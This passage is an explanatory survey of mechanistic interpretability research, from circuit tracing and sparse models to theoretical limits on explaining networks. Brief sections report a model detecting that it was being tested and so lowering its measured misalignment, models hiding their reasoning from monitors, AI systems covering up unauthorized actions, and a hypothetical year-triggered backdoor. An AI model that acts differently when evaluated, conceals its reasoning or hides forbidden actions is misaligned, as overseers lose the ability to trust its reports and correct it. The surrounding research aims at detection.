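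Ameisen and colleagues interpret the evidence in much the same way. Their features resemble Nikankin's heuristics, and some also have patterns like those of the neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark described with waves. The match isn't complete, because Haiku's graph also contained features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, and no regularly repeating pattern fits the numbers that begin with 9. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's models, too, keeping only the helix preserved much of the performance but not all of it.

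The accounts differ on how unified the method is. The helix suggests a single, somewhat noisy procedure for all numbers. Ameisen and colleagues found almost no features for the full answer before the last few layers, and they describe a collection of partial methods rather than a coherent program. But their features come from a transcoder trained to use few features at a time, which may split a smooth rotation into separate rules, just as a dictionary can split a ring of months into pieces. They acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide the computation, and they leave the underlying representation to future work.

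### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku represented possible rhyming words before it began the second line of a poem. They had expected the model, which produces one token at a time, to start each line without a plan and look for a rhyme when it reached the end. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, and they also influenced words in the middle of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit".

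The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. The line Haiku wrote next ended in the inserted word 70% of the time. When they didn't intervene, they found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. Either Haiku doesn't always plan or the transcoder lacks features for some of the words.

### Training for readable circuits

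Researchers use attribution graphs to try to simplify a network that nobody designed to be readable. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers with very few connections. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron interacted with few others.

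One of their models had learned to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. To find the circuit, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance on this task. What remained was small enough to describe in full:

- In the first layer, one neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
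- In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the current position.
- The copied value determines which mark the model predicts.

On the tasks the researchers tested, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. But the sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

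Gao and colleagues showed that a network can learn a useful task from text in a form that people can follow from input to output. Ordinary models might do the same task differently, so this result doesn't show how they do it. The researchers tried to connect their sparse models to existing dense ones, but the results were preliminary.

### Reading out what a model could say

In a July 2026 paper, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic study verbalizable representations, which are those a model can put into words. This is a narrower aim than tracing whole circuits. They introduce a tool called the Jacobian lens to read these representations in the middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that shows how much each later number changes when each earlier number changes slightly.

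Suppose raising a certain activation by 0.01 raises the score of "Texas" by 0.02 in one passage and by 0.04 in another. The slopes are 2 and 4, and their average is 3. If the activation is 0.5 in a new passage, it adds 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to the reading for "Texas". Doing this for all activations in a layer gives a list of words the layer tends to promote, even if the model never writes them.

The lens uses one table of averages per layer, which makes it simple to apply but imprecise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that slopes at some positions in the text are very noisy and spoil the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, calculates separate slopes for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it was better at finding the intermediate results a model used in its reasoning. They ask readers to treat this as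 an early result.

On the Dallas prompt, such a lens might show "Texas" in the middle layers without showing how the model got from Dallas to Texas. It is much easier to read than an attribution graph, but it leaves out the connections between features, which are the main point of the graph.

### Two teams change their priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain that progress had disappointed them, both in their own work and in that of others. They give several technical reasons:

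- Dictionaries still have large approximation errors, with no sign that these will go away.
- When researchers remove one part of a network, other parts can compensate, so the intervention doesn't show clearly what the part did.
- Models now write long chains of reasoning, use tools and take many turns, so a behaviour can depend on far more computation than a single prediction.
- Networks designed to be readable, like the sparse transformers, show no sign of becoming cheap enough for the largest models.

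The team now prefers problems where researchers can measure whether a method helped. Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. In some of these tests, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, partly because the model detected that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations that represented being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, which didn't require knowing the circuit behind the behaviour.

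The DeepMind researchers regard complete reverse engineering as one bet among several and want to judge it by results on practical tasks, not by approximation error. They don't claim that it is impossible or that everyone should stop pursuing it. They say dictionaries have led to real discoveries, including the planning of rhymes, and still consider them useful when researchers don't know what to look for.

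A year later, Anthropic's team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main focus had been a long-term effort to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research on model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

Lindsey's opening reasons are mainly about urgency. Developers catch many problems by reading the reasoning that models write before they answer, but newer models can do more of that reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Inspecting activations directly is therefore more important, even with tools that explain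 only part of the computation.

The team also investigates specific incidents. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey writes that finding the cause often depends on learning what the model was "thinking" at the time and which parts of the context led to its decision. An investigator who can learn both about an incident may not need a map of the rest of the network.

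## Theoretical limits: why access to the weights is not an explanation

An investigator at Anthropic can look up any weight in Claude and record any activation, but still has to work out what the model was doing. Better tools may reduce that problem, but there are four theoretical reasons, each with different weaknesses, to expect that some of it would remain: training doesn't determine the mechanism, several explanations can fit the same network, the search for circuits can take too long, and a complete explanation may be too long to read.

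### Same loss, different computation

Swapping two neurons in a feed-forward layer, together with all their weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. A layer with m neurons has m! (m × (m−1) × … × 1) orderings. For the 2,048 neurons in one layer of the original transformer, that is about 10⁵⁸⁹⁴ networks with identical behaviour. This does not make the network harder to understand, because anyone who understands one of them understands all the others after relabelling the neurons.

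The real problem is networks that reach the same answers in different ways. Take "exclusive or", where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and otherwise 0. Here are two small networks that compute it with ReLU:

A = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)

B = ReLU(x + y) − 2 × ReLU(x + y − 1)

Network A detects x without y and y without x. Network B counts the ones and cancels the count if there are two. Both compute XOR correctly on all four binary inputs, so they have the same loss, and more training data of the same kind could never distinguish them. They are still different functions, because A outputs 0 and B outputs 1 when both inputs are 0.5.

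*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two larger networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so one picture shows the network's behaviour on every possible input. Each neuron's activations also form a picture, which makes it easy to see how the network builds up the skull.

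The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by picking their favourites from 15 at a time. The researchers made the second by giving the same architecture random weights and training it with gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two networks produce skulls that look identical, but they do so in different ways. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different neurons correspond to the shape of the head, the eyes and the mouth. The trained network handles the two sides separately until the output layer, using many irregular patterns that look nothing like a skull.

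Changing one weight in the evolved network might make the skull open its mouth or wink. In the trained network, every such change produced a meaningless distortion. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network represents one regularity several times in separate pieces, and entangled because the pieces interfere with one another.

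The researchers tested whether the trained network is as orderly as the evolved one along directions that don't line up with its neurons. They plotted the directions in which the activations vary most, and they changed all the weights at once in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The trained network still looked disorganised, while the evolved one still produced sensible variations.

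The skulls show that a network can behave perfectly on every input without having an orderly mechanism, but they are much weaker evidence of how common the problem is in language models. The trained network saw a single image, so it had little to gain from learning symmetry once and reusing it. A language model trains on text about people counting pencils, chickens and many other things, and it has limited room to store a separate method for each. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might lead a network to unify its fragments. Gradient descent may not be the cause of the fragmentation, since in an earlier study they cite, the evolutionary algorithm behind Picbreeder also produced bloated networks when researchers gave it finished images as targets.

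Kumar and colleagues' direct evidence about language models comes from behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but said that 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese made 10 animals. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. They consider GPT-3's errors clear evidence of separate algorithms for different objects. That seems too strong, because a single algorithm that reads numbers less reliably in sentences about animals would fail in the same way. They also cite Claude's addition of 36 and 59, which does rely on several partial methods. But one of the last-digit features used in that sum also worked in a journal citation, and a fractured network should lack that kind of reuse.

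This first argument limits what we can infer from a model's loss or answers. It doesn't apply to someone who can read the weights, because the weights determine whether a network is A or B.

### One network, several explanations

Sometimes, though, the weights are compatible with more than one explanation. Suppose a network computes half of A plus half of B, and answers "yes" if the result is above 0.25. It has four neurons:

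| Neuron | Activation | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU(x − y) | 0.5 |
| 2 | ReLU(y − x) | 0.5 |
| 3 | ReLU(x + y) | 0.5 |
| 4 | ReLU(x + y − 1) | −1 |

A common test for a circuit is to set every neuron outside it to zero and check whether the network's answers stay the same. The network's four neurons have 16 possible subsets, and six of them pass this test on all four inputs. The two smallest are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, which share no neurons and correspond to different explanations of how the network works.

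Even one circuit can have several interpretations. Neurons 1 and 2 are never active together on the four inputs, so "or" and "exclusive or" both describe the last step correctly for every input. The number of valid circuits also depends on how strict the test is. If "yes" requires a result above 0.75, the full network still gets every answer right, but now no smaller set of neurons does. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) warns that methods for finding circuits are similarly sensitive to metrics and thresholds.

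In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied this systematically, using Boolean functions like "exclusive or" and networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They tried both of the usual strategies. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for the activations that carry its variables. To test a match found the second way, researchers copy those activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. A perfect score means the output always changes as predicted.

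Neither strategy led to a unique explanation. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Several algorithms got perfect scores on the copying test, and one algorithm could match several parts of the same network equally well.

Small networks probably make such coincidences more common, because a wrong explanation can fail on only a few inputs. Some of the ambiguity also comes from weak tests. In the four-neuron network, removing either neurons 1 and 2 or neurons 3 and 4 doesn't change any of the answers, so an explanation that relies on only one pair must be incomplete. An unusual input, such as x = 1 and y = 0.6, also exposes the problem. The network's result is 0.4, which means "yes", but either circuit alone gives 0.2, which means "no". The better explanation is that the network computes "exclusive or" twice and adds the results.

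Several algorithms passed the copying test, which already involves intervening in the network, so tougher tests may not always narrow the candidates to one. Whether that matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer may not need to choose between two explanations if both predict what a model will do and how to change it. But an auditor who wants to know whether a model was lying or mistaken needs to choose if the explanations disagree about that.

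### How hard it is to find a circuit

Listing every subset is easy with four neurons. With 40 there are about a trillion subsets, and with 300 there are more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether a cleverer method could always avoid such a search. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which are networks made only of feed-forward layers. One of their results concerns this question:

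Given a network, one input and a size limit, is there a circuit within the limit that gives the same output on that input as the whole network?

They prove that this problem is NP-complete. You can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it once. But a method that found the answer quickly for every possible network would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

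If the circuit has to match the network on every input, the problem moves up to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe is even harder. Even checking a proposed circuit is difficult, because a network with 100 on-or-off input values has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, and the circuit might fail on only one of them.

A quasi-minimal circuit is easier to find, because it only has to contain at least one neuron whose removal would change the answer. To find such a circuit, you can remove neurons in any order and stop just before the answer changes. This takes at most one test per neuron, but it may leave many unnecessary neurons in the circuit. In the four-neuron network, if you remove neuron 1 and then try neuron 3, the answer changes, so you keep neurons 2, 3 and 4, although neuron 2 isn't needed.

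These results describe the worst case across all possible networks, including ones built to encode a difficult puzzle. Checking the logic of a computer chip also involves an NP-complete problem, but engineers routinely solve enormous cases of it because real chips have structure that software can exploit. Trained networks might have helpful structure too. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possibility, but they think the evidence so far is against it.

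Researchers can also accept a circuit that may not be the smallest. The method behind the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku avoids searching through all subsets of features by computing each feature's effect directly and dropping the features with the weakest effects. As a result, nobody knows whether a much smaller graph would have explained the answer equally well. So hardness rules out a fast method that is guaranteed to find the best circuit in any network, but leaves open the possibility of useful methods for the networks people actually train.

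### A description can't be shorter than the facts

Even with unlimited time to search, Shannon's limit on lossless codes would still apply to explanations. A description from which you can recover b bits of patternless information must be at least b bits long on average, however well you understand the network.

If a trillion-parameter model stores 2 trillion bits, the lower of the earlier estimates, a faithful account of everything it stores needs at least 2 trillion bits. English carries about one bit per character, so an account written in English would be around 2 trillion characters long. Someone reading 300 words a minute without a break would need about 2,000 years to finish it.

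Much of that account would be dull. The more interesting question is how short an explanation of a network's systematic behavior can be, and how we would know whether it is good.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used mathematical proof to study model performance. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had one attention head and no feed-forward layers, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

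The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. On average, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. If the input is 62, 62, 62, 63, then 63 gets about 53% of the attention, more than the three 62s combined.

You can prove that a network has at least a certain accuracy by running it on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. This proof requires no understanding of the network, but it is very long. Knowing the mechanism lets you skip cases. Gross and colleagues proved that they only needed to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the network is right on the relevant sequences of this kind, it must also be right on the skipped ones. Because attention depends mainly on a number's size, their shortest proofs could also treat all sufficiently small numbers alike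 and assume the worst about them.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention depends on size | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Understanding the mechanism made the proofs millions of times shorter, but the guarantees became weaker. The guarantees also depended on how accurate the understanding was. In some of the shortest proofs, the researchers assumed that attention scores vary along only one direction. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee was stronger for networks where this assumption was closer to true. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to judge mechanistic explanations more generally, because such proofs test both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

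The guarantees weakened because a proof has to allow for the worst case. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which raises or lowers a score by 0.1. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel and typically total around 1. Unless you can prove that they cancel, you have to allow for a total of 10. Gross and colleagues found that such errors grew from one matrix to the next until some bounds were useless, even though the real errors were small. They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why the errors don't build up.

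They also couldn't find a much shorter proof for the part of the network that copies numbers, because they didn't fully understand how it worked. The network had only one attention head and one simple task. The experiment supports a link between understanding and short proofs, but it gives little reason to expect useful proofs about a large language model.

### Surprise accounting

Jacob Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported the work on compact proofs. In a 2024 ARC post, *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, he argues that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. He would instead assume that there is no hidden structure unless someone points it out. Mathematicians reason this way when they estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although nobody has proved it. Such an explanation can turn out to be wrong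 when someone finds more structure.

To judge such explanations, the post counts bits of surprise:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts the things the explanation has to point out. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be if those things were all you knew. Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The circuit looks random, but its output is always TRUE. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs. Without any explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is one bit, so the total is 256 bits.

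The final gate is an OR gate, which gives TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. Pointing this out takes 1 bit and reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits. The full explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the top half, so one of the two is always TRUE.

| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
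|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates makes the last step possible, but it hardly lowers the total by itself, so a researcher who stopped after finding it might have thought it was useless. Hilton knows that 23 bits is the best possible result, barring a fluke, because he chose the top half at random and built the bottom half from it, but nobody knows this much about a trained language model.

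The bit counts also depend on what else the circuit could have been. Stating that "the final gate is OR" takes 1 bit if AND and OR were the only options, but about 3.3 bits if the designer could have picked any of ten kinds of gate. A neural network has no obvious list of alternatives, so this part of the method remains unsettled.

Still, the idea has already helped ARC's researchers estimate the accuracy of the network that finds the largest of four numbers. They approximated the leftover errors instead of assuming the worst case, and their estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

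### When a short explanation is enough

Surprise accounting also offers a sensible way to judge whether a lookup table counts as an explanation. If a network has memorised random birthplaces, no explanation can be shorter than a list of them, so the list is good enough. But for addition modulo 113, a list of all 12,769 answers would take about 87,000 bits, while the circular method can be described in half a page. If a network uses this method, that description is a much better explanation than the list.

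The best reply to the argument from length is that a model's general machinery might be short to describe even if the facts it stores are not, just as you can explain how a library's catalogue works without reciting the titles. For example, "the model finds the state, then the capital of that state" covers many cities without listing them. Researchers don't yet know how much of a large model is machinery of this kind. Small networks sometimes use a collection of shortcuts where a single rule would have worked, and a long list of shortcuts also needs a long explanation.

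Explaining one behaviour also requires understanding only part of the network. To explain how Haiku adds two numbers, you don't need to know what it has learned about Korean poetry. But some safety questions are about what a model will never do, and for those you can't assume that any part of the network is irrelevant. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If one input in a billion triggers the bad behaviour, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. Hilton argues that looking at a model's internals is a more promising way to estimate such risks than testing its outputs. His team has tried this on transformers with one to four layers.

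### What would count as a validated explanation

According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), researchers understand a network to the extent that they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve practical goals. To gain this understanding, they need to divide the network into parts, describe what the parts do, and validate the descriptions.

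By this standard, an explanation must make predictions that could fail, but it needn't be unique, minimal or complete. The claim that the four-neuron network uses neurons 1 and 2 predicts that removing them will change its answers, but the answers stay the same. The labels in the dispute over readable neurons need the same kind of test.

The strongest checks test a method on a network with a known property. Sharkey and colleagues discuss these networks, called model organisms, and shared benchmarks for comparing methods. The artificial activations with known directions were a test of this kind for sparse autoencoders, and they revealed a failure despite good reconstruction scores. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a planted mechanism may be much easier to find than one that emerged from training on trillions of tokens.
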